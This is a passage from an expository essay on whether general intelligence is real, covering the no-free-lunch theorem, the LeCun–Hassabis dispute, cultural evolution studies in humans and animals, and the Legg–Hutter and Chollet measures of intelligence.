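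For example, suppose an island has three kinds of berry, red, blue and white, and each kind is either edible or not. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules about which kinds are edible. A castaway learns whether the red and blue berries are edible and has to guess about the white ones. Whatever she has learned, two of the eight rules still fit, one in which the white berries are edible and one in which they aren't. If all eight rules were equally probable to begin with, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, however clever she is and however much botany she has studied.

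Now suppose instead that the two constant rules, "all edible" and "none edible", have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. If the red and blue berries are both edible, the remaining rules are "all edible", at 1/4, and "all except white", at 1/12. The first is three times as probable as the second, so a castaway who expects the white berries to be edible too is right three times in four.

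| Red and blue berries | Chance of this case | Best guess about white is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Neither edible | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| One edible, one not | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When the first two kinds differ there is no pattern to continue, and any guess is right half the time. Over all cases, the castaway who expects patterns to continue succeeds at this rate:

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

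A castaway who always expects the pattern to break would be right only one time in three. But if the constant rules never held and the other six were equally probable, the first castaway would be the one who was right only one time in three, so neither is the better learner in every world.

The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some assumption about the world, called an inductive bias, and that the assumption has to be roughly true. Every learner, including a person, is a specialist in this sense, but how narrow a specialist it is depends on the assumption. The assumption that nearby nerve fibres carry signals from nearby points helps with little besides vision, while the assumption that simple patterns tend to continue may help with almost everything.

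### Learning in an orderly world

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real problems share enough structure that a preference for simplicity works across many fields. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating ones and zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

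Nearly all possible data resemble the coin tosses. If *K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* of *n* bits, and every string is equally probable, then

P(*K*(*x*) ≤ *n* − *k*) ≤ 2^(1−*k*)

At most one string in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem is therefore almost entirely over noise, in which there is nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets, by contrast, could be compressed a great deal.

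They also tested whether one kind of learner could handle very different subjects. They took tables of figures, including records used to predict airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into an image in which every pixel stood for one column. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed to recognise pictures, on these images. The networks still predicted well, although a table has no spatial layout to exploit. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences with more complicated rules. One simple sequence is 0, 3, 8, 15, in which the term at position *i*, counting from zero, is *i* × (*i* + 2). Even untrained language models with random settings tended to produce simple sequences.

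These results show that the theorem does not make a broad learner impossible. They also weaken it as an objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simple environments more weight instead of averaging uniformly. Most of the environments in that definition would still be too complex for any finite system, so the ideal remains unattainable, though for a different reason.

LeCun could reply that people collected all these datasets because they already saw something in them worth predicting. The tests show that problems within the human range have much in common, but they don't show how much lies outside that range. An orderly world may also contain simple patterns that nobody can find. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but someone who saw a few hundred of them from far along the sequence, without being told what they were, would take them for noise.

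Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument for specialisation is that resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few should do better at them. They suggest that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. But dividing energy is this harmful only if the system has to learn each task from scratch. A person who has learned French, for example, spends less effort on Italian. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and note that it can also do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to find out which happens more often.

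### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis answered LeCun on X later in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that in practice, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines".

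Hassabis also used chess as evidence that human ability is general. Carlsen does not play perfectly because he has limited memory and limited time for each move. Hassabis was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is the weakest of his three examples, because people invented it for their own enjoyment, and a game that human minds could not cope with would have died out. The 747 is much better evidence that people can learn things far from anything their ancestors did, because it depends on aerodynamics, which nobody designed to suit human minds.

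Goldfeder and colleagues respond in their paper that they haven't confused the two ideas, because they think humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn any computable task. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". On this view, people feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

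Humans can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but the same is true of every possible machine. Suppose a rule sorts objects into two classes using 100 yes-or-no features. There are about 10³⁰ possible objects, so an arbitrary rule takes about 10³⁰ bits to write down, far more than all the world's computers can store. If generality meant the fraction of such rules that a mind could represent, a physicist, a chimpanzee, a pocket calculator and any AI system that LeCun hopes to build would all score practically zero. Because this measure can't separate a physicist from a calculator, it is not much use for deciding whether humans are general.

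### What a universal computer can learn

In 1936, Alan Turing described an idealised computer with unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program that any other computer can run. A person with enough paper and patience can follow such a program by hand, so in this sense people can compute anything a computer can.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. He argues that the brain is already a universal computer, so if another being grasped something that humans could not, the difference would have to lie in speed or memory, both of which people can increase with technology. This view rules out the unthinkable thoughts that Hamming suggested, though some thoughts would take an unaided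 person too long.

"Too long" can be a serious limit, however. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second and spends one minute on a move. A person doing the same calculation by hand, at a minute per position and without sleeping, would need about 114 years. Yampolskiy proposes to count a task as unlearnable for humans if they could not learn it in even 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan. This person would pass that limit before finishing her second move. She could in principle play as well as the program, but we can't use that fact to predict who would win.

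Running a program is also different from finding one. After 114 years the person would have a good move but no better understanding of chess, because someone else wrote the instructions. A home computer from the 1980s is a universal Turing machine except for its limited memory, and nobody thinks it could learn physics. Deutsch would agree that a computer needs the right program before it can explain anything, but he claims that people already have that program. Their success in science supports this, but science contains only the explanations people have managed to find, so any that were beyond them would be missing from it.

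No computer program can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows this for prediction. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run it at every step and write down the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong. So neither an AI model nor a brain that works like a computer can literally learn anything computable, though such sequences are contrived and failing at them would hardly matter in practice.

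AI models also have more ordinary limits. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the design behind today's language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input. Even a model that can write out its reasoning in steps has room for only a finite amount of text, so it is not fully equivalent to a Turing machine. Neither is a person with a finite supply of paper. Both can fairly be called approximately equivalent to one, but that description fits good and bad learners alike, so it leaves out all the practical differences between them.

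### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It need not have these skills at the start. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills, and they object to long checklists of abilities because no list could be complete.

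The emphasis on learning improves on definitions that only count existing skills. It also fits LeCun's paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. Defenders of general intelligence mean something close to this by the term. A machine with SAI would also satisfy many of the definitions that the paper rejects, once it had learned the relevant tasks.

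The proposal has some of the same faults as those it criticizes. Measuring how fast a system adapts requires choosing tasks, and "any task humans can do" is as long a list as OpenAI's. Outside the human range, the proposal includes only useful tasks, to exclude infinitely many pointless ones. It leaves "utility" undefined, with the claim that the choice of definition hardly affects the argument, but that choice would affect any test. Speed is also ambiguous, because it can be measured in days or in practice games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in only three days, but it needed millions of games, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

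### How much of the dispute is about words

LeCun and Hassabis both accept that no finite system can be good at everything, that people learn a remarkable range of things, and that Carlsen loses to computers. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that both men, in separate remarks, also said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Much of their December 2025 dispute would disappear if they agreed to use "universal" for the unattainable ideal and "broad" for the ability people have.

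Yampolskiy mistakenly draws a conclusion about the speed of AI progress from a definition. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if another agent can learn even one thing that they cannot, and AGI is the same thing as superintelligence. He then infers that the debate about how quickly AI would pass from one to the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But his definition only changes which machine is called AGI, and cannot determine how long engineers will take to get from a machine that learns as well as a person to one that learns much better.

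The factual question is how far human learning extends beyond the tasks that human ancestors faced, and how quickly it gets worse as tasks become less like those. Chollet saw that the answer matters for AI. If humans have something close to a universal method of learning, AI researchers could look for it, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it. If humans instead have a broad collection of abilities that happens to suit human concerns, there is no such method to copy, and a machine could be far ahead of people in some fields and still behind in others.

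Neither side has measured this directly. The best evidence is the comparison of shortest and longest routes, because it changes one feature of a task and holds the rest constant. It suggests that people can do much worse on a task that differs only slightly from what they are used to. But the people tested judged by eye, and someone who knew some mathematics could do better at once by writing down the farthest-point rule. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is nearly impossible in the head but only tedious on paper. People learn most of the subjects furthest from ancestral life, including orbital mechanics, using notation, instruments and teachers, so testing individuals without these aids would show a much narrower range of ability than testing people who have them.

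## The case that human ability comes from culture

Several anthropologists and psychologists think that most human ability comes from what people get from others, including teaching, notation and instruments. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one of the habitats that humans occupy. People manage because of cumulative culture, which produced the kayak and eventually the rocket. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who has spent decades comparing apes with children, likens the process to a ratchet, which turns forwards but cannot slip back.

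Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding what others think. But they argue that this is not enough to explain how a species of tropical foragers reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago.

### Living in the Arctic

King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, has no trees and average winter temperatures between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik Inuit and their neighbours made parkas from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with thread twisted from sinew. They carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them with a wick of moss. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole with snow and tethered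 a bit of down over the rest. Then he waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, and struck when the down moved.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, three years' food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the crew set out on foot, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. As Boyd notes in *Culture*, Inuit had been raising children in the same region for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik Inuit to sew furs, catch seals and drive dogs. His expedition survived both winters and became the first to sail the whole passage.

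However, Amundsen had only six companions, and hunting grounds that can feed a few families may not feed 129 men. Franklin's crew also had ships' stores at first, so they had less reason to practise hunting until they were already weak. Even so, Amundsen's men learned skills from the Inuit in two winters that Franklin's well-equipped expedition had failed to work out on its own.

A case from Greenland avoids these problems, because the people had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and the three-pronged spears they used for fishing. The survivors included capable adults who remembered these tools and had strong incentives to replace them, but in about forty years the small group did not work out how to make them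 again, and its population fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

People also follow useful practices without knowing why they work. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, give the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong and might conclude that the step was unnecessary. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish that can contain toxins, and Boyd and colleagues report that the women give quite different reasons for this taboo. These cases show that a practice can survive without anyone understanding it, though someone may have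 understood it when it began.

### How copying leads to improvement

Copying seems an obvious advantage, because it saves people the trouble of finding things out. But evolutionary models show that this saving alone would not help a population in the long run. Suppose that the best way to hunt changes from time to time, that knowing it is worth 10 units of food, and that working it out costs 3. Anyone who works it out ends up with 7. Copiers pay nothing, but they may copy somebody whose method is out of date. If a fraction *q* of people copy, and the best method changes with probability *u* in each generation, a copier's chance of getting the right method settles at

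*p* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*) / (1 − (1 − *u*)*q*)

With a 10% chance of change, the first few copiers are right about 90% of the time and average 9 units, so copying spreads. People then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When about 74% of people copy, copiers are right only 70% of the time and average 7 units, the same as everyone else. The population is then no better off than when nobody copied.

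Copying makes a population better off only if it helps people produce knowledge as well as spread it, and Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it could. A hunter can trust his own observations when they are clear and copy others when they are not. He can start with his father's bow and try to improve it slightly, which is much easier than designing a bow from nothing. He can also copy the shape of one good archer's bow and the plaiting of another's, and the result may be better than either, even if he cannot say why. All three require somebody who can observe, experiment or recognise success, so the cultural account also depends on capable individuals.

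The history of the kayak keel in West Greenland shows how reasoning and luck can combine. Hunters there could not aim guns from their kayaks, because the boats veered off course as soon as they stopped paddling. To solve this, a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a partly submerged board to his stern in 1824, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made even worse copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where they happened to work well. Other hunters refined the design over the next fifty years.

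*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a device can improve while its users' understanding does not. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. According to CNRS, the French national research centre, the wheel goes faster if the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass is higher. Moving one weight outwards therefore tends to slow the wheel, but can also help it accelerate by raising the centre of mass.

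The participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, after seeing the previous person's last two settings and the wheel speeds they produced. Everyone also predicted which wheel would go faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs tested understanding of the distance from the axle, and five the centre of mass. Derex and colleagues had predicted that the wheels would get faster along the chains but that scores on this test would not rise, and both predictions were correct.

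In a second version, participants could also pass on a theory of how the wheel worked, but this had no noticeable effect on the pace of improvement. Derex and colleagues found that most theories dealt with only one of the two factors. The people who received these theories tried a narrower range of settings, so an incomplete explanation can hold people back.

The wheel is easy to improve without understanding it, since it has four movable parts and people can measure its exact speed after every run. A seal hunter who changes his harpoon may need a whole winter to find out whether it is better. The finding about understanding is also less secure now, because François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021 and found that people's understanding did increase along the chains as the wheels got faster. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can improve a device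 before they understand it, but that their understanding often improves along with the device.

### Apes and small children

If humans are simply more intelligent than apes, small children should do better than apes at every kind of mental task, but if humans have a special talent for learning from one another, children should be ahead mainly in social tasks. To test these predictions, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

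| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which children use to learn other skills from their culture.

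The scores on individual tasks fit this pattern less well. Children and chimpanzees tied on causality only because of one task, a single trial in which they had to use a stick to pull in a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Without the task of learning by demonstration, the children's lead on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

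Later studies raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes, despite having much smaller brains. Ravens also did about as well as apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either brain size matters little for such tasks or the tasks are too simple to reveal important differences. If the tasks are too simple, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence against a difference in general intelligence. The comparison was also between chimpanzees who were ten years old on average and children who had most of their mental development ahead of them.

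The social tasks may instead have favoured the children because of their experience with people. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* points out that children need about nine months of life among people before they can follow a pointing finger to something nearby, and almost twice as long if the object is behind them. Most apes in these experiments have had no comparable experience. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, suggests that early life could produce much of the difference. Moore (2025) explains in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* that a young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, whereas a human baby is mentally alert long before it can move about, so it watches the people who look after it. On this view, a special interest in other people could develop without a separate evolved mechanism for it.

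### The three-stage puzzle box

Herrmann's tasks measured whether participants could learn something from others, but not whether they could build on it. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, used a puzzle box in which each solution depended on the one before. Sliding a door revealed a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best. The animals got carrot, apple and then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

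Of 33 chimpanzees who had 30 hours with the box, one solved the third stage and four others reached the second. Further groups did not do much better, even though a trained chimpanzee demonstrated all three stages. No capuchin monkey solved the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 solved it, with only two and a half hours to try.

The children also behaved differently. They gave one another instructions, copied what they saw, and on 215 occasions gave away rewards they had won. The researchers never saw a chimpanzee or capuchin give food away voluntarily. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied others. Of the eight who failed to solve even the first stage, seven had no such help.

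Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success, but the correlations allow other explanations. A child who spends longer at the box has more chances both to solve it and to receive advice. All the teaching involved speech, so the experiment cannot separate a talent for teaching from whatever enables children to learn a language. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner argued that the data do not show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture, because they can imitate and help others but take longer to invent and spread a new behaviour.

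Reluctance to change may be part of the chimpanzees' difficulty. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to open a box and then saw a better one. Only a few switched while the old method still worked reasonably well, but once the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled companion switched. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, ran a similar test with 167 children aged three to five. Most switched to the better method, although many later went back to the old one at least once. So flexibility, which is useful well outside social life, may be as important for cumulative culture as the ability to copy.

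Cumulative culture does not always require exact imitation. Many researchers have considered it essential, and Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, argue that improvements cannot accumulate if people keep losing them. But *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports an experiment in which 700 people in 70 small groups made paper aeroplanes, and later members improved on earlier designs even when they could not watch anyone at work. People who understand how an aeroplane flies can learn a lot from looking at a finished one, but without that understanding they may have to copy every fold.

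### Culture in other animals

Experiments show that humans are not the only animals that can learn from others what they could not invent alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in total, a puzzle box and everything they needed to work it. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

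Alice Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees. To reach sugar water in a puzzle box, a bee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push another, and the first push earned no reward. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step too. But a third of the bees placed with a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward. A bumblebee's brain has about a million neurons, so this kind of social learning needs neither a large brain nor general intelligence. In both experiments, however, humans supplied the original solution.

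Field observations suggest that chimpanzees may also build on their own inventions. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's claim that chimpanzees' methods of cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites have become more complex over time. Some populations use techniques that look like additions to simpler ones found elsewhere, but this history is inferred because nobody saw the additions happen. In 2024 Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues found genetic evidence that populations with similar complex tool sets had exchanged migrants in the past, as one would expect if techniques spread between groups.

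Such findings led Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman to propose in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. One of their examples is leafcutter ants, which farm a fungus. Young queens take some of it from their mother's nest to start their own, and over millions of years the crop has become quite unlike its wild relatives. Animal traditions like this can accumulate changes but seem to stay within limits, whereas humans keep finding new kinds of things to do. Morgan and Feldman suspect that animals have trouble imagining long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals. To make a harpoon, for example, a person may need to find antler and first make a tool to cut it.

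This distinction fits the experiments better than simply dividing species into those with cumulative culture and those without, but it is hard to test because no observation can show that a tradition will never reach a limit. Early human technology did not look open-ended either. *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, at least twice the size of a living ape's and three-quarters the size of ours, according to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013). Yet the handaxe remained almost unchanged for more than a million years. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until fairly recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by animals without cultural learning. Wood and skins rarely survive, so the stone tools may make early technology look more static than it was, but a large brain clearly did not lead quickly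 to a long series of inventions.

### The case for cleverer individuals

Steven Pinker defended the main alternative to the cultural view in 2010. He argued that humans live in a "cognitive niche", meaning that they survive by working out how things behave and using that knowledge to overcome the defences of plants and animals. A hunter can design another trap within days, while a deer species needs many generations to evolve a defence against the first. Pinker thinks language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability because people can share know-how without losing it. He also thinks the same abilities made science possible when people began applying concepts of space and force to abstract subjects and combining ideas in new ways.

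Boyd and his colleagues' Arctic examples are strong evidence that individuals cannot design all they need to survive in a new habitat, but weaker evidence against Pinker's full account, which includes sharing and accumulating knowledge. The two sides mainly disagree about where improvements come from. Pinker attributes them largely to people who understand what they are doing, while proponents of the cultural account give more credit to small changes, luck and the copying of successful people. Reimer's rudder supports both views, and nobody knows how most ancient tools were improved.

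Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in 2020 that research on culture had neglected technical reasoning, the ability to work out what physical objects can do to one another. People with certain injuries to the left side of the brain have difficulty using familiar tools and choosing an object to solve a new mechanical problem, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same reasoning. Technical reasoning would also help people copy techniques, because a learner who sees that a harpoon head has to turn sideways inside the seal knows which details to reproduce. The brain injuries are good evidence that tool use requires more than social skill. But technical reasoning might be a specialized ability, since it would not help anyone learn grammar or negotiate a marriage.

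Evidence for a broader ability comes from animals. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues, draws partly on studies of mice. In one study, a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in performance across five learning tasks. Like the g factor in people, this factor cannot explain the gap between species. A 2011 comparison of 62 primate species by Simon Reader and colleagues is more relevant. Species with many reports of innovation also tended to have many reports of tool use and learning from others, and one factor accounted for more than 65% of the variation. Such a close link would be surprising if social learning were completely separate from the other abilities.

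In 2024 Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can process. In their view, a general increase in capacity could have made language, mathematics and complex planning possible without a new mechanism for each. A difference in degree might then look like a difference in kind. If a task requires keeping five things in mind at once, an animal that can manage only four will always fail, while one that can manage six may find it easy. The proposal explains why humans are better at so many unrelated things, but it does not easily explain why they are no better at some tasks, such as those on which toddlers and chimpanzees tied. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that those tasks were within an ape's capacity.

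Neuron counts make a large difference in capacity between humans and chimpanzees plausible. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, while a chimpanzee has perhaps six billion in the cortex. The human count is roughly what one would expect of a primate brain that size. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than six billion are in the cortex, so cortical neuron count fits human abilities better than brain size does. The long-finned pilot whale is an exception. Another team estimated that it has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human, yet it has no technology. A high count is therefore not enough to produce technology, but we can't tell from the whale how much the count contributes, because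 an animal without hands, fire or dry land might have no technology however intelligent it was.

### What culture needs from a learner

Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, social learning and accumulated knowledge all at once, so comparing the two species cannot easily show how much each contributes. Comparisons in which only one of these varies much are more informative. Amundsen's crew and Franklin's had the same kind of brain, but Amundsen's had access to Netsilik knowledge, which made a great difference. Conversely, apes raised by people have human company without a human brain, and their limits show that culture cannot produce human abilities in just any brain. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Other apes have learned basic sign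 language and simple arithmetic, but *The Evolution of Intelligence* endorses a rule of thumb that great apes normally reach the level of a child of three and a half and go no further.

The ability to invent and the ability to learn from others may also have evolved together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild, and they solved more of the problems, although both groups lived in similar conditions. This fits the idea that natural selection for learning from others also improved the ability to learn alone. However, the study compared only two species, which also differ in other ways.

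*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, published in July 2026, uses a model to give a reason for the connection. In the model, social learning becomes established only when individuals can take in an intermediate amount of information. If they can take in very little, their behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying, and if they can take in a great deal, they hardly need to copy. Humans seem to be an exception, since they have highly developed brains and still learn most things from others. But they also keep changing their surroundings, which keeps creating problems too hard for any one person.

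Whether culture needs a *general* learner depends partly on what people are learning. Preparing manioc safely requires little more than patience and faithful copying, and bumblebees can learn a two-step trick. Algebra is different because pupils have to solve equations that the teacher never demonstrated. A child who grows up among the Netsilik learns to hunt seals, but the same child brought up in Leipzig would learn to read and do fractions. Her ability to learn must therefore work on a very wide range of subjects. It might still have begun as a social skill, such as unusual attention to what other people mean, combined with a larger memory. Experiments that follow the same children for years could show whether early skill at learning from others predicts later success in mathematics better than early skill at solving problems alone.

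## Generality as a matter of degree

A child can learn a wider range of things than a chimpanzee can, and a chimpanzee a wider range than a bumblebee. We can make these comparisons without knowing whether human generality comes from one central ability, many specialised ones or culture. They suggest that generality is a matter of degree. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that general intelligence "is not a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks". Researchers have proposed several ways to measure it, but they disagree about what to count, and a system that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

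### A sum over all environments

The most ambitious proposal is the mathematical definition of universal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. The player is the agent, the coins and the rules are the environment, and the money she wins is the reward.

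They score an agent π by adding up its performance in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

*V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist masters the simplest and gets no reward in the others, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in each.

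| Length of environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.50 | 0.4375 |

The specialist scores higher despite failing in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined. Under this formula, an agent's score depends on the total weight of the environments it handles well, not on how many there are. A specialist in the 3-bit environment would score only 0.125.

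Deep Blue scores very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it specializes in something complicated. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to write down, perfect play would raise its score by a number with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the action with the best record. The learner would lose every game of chess, but it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

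Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter think the tests are right to do so.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages can change an environment's complexity only by a limited amount, because a program that translates between the two languages has a fixed length, but a few bits may be enough to change the ranking. If another language swapped the lengths of the first and third environments in the table, the specialist's score would fall to 0.125 and the generalist's would stay at 0.4375. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem but expect it to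 be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language is simple. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), however, cites later work by Hutter and Jan Leike and describes the choice of language as "highly nontrivial".

Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that the definition is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. They don't know how well a person would do, but they think people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain handles information from the human senses.

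They also leave out the computing power an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

### Efficiency of learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. By efficiency he means efficient use of knowledge and experience more than of computing power. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

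Suppose three programs play a new board game equally well. One learned it in 20 games, another needed 20 million, and a programmer wrote the winning strategy into the third. A tournament would not reveal these differences, but Chollet would rate the program that needed 20 games as the most intelligent.

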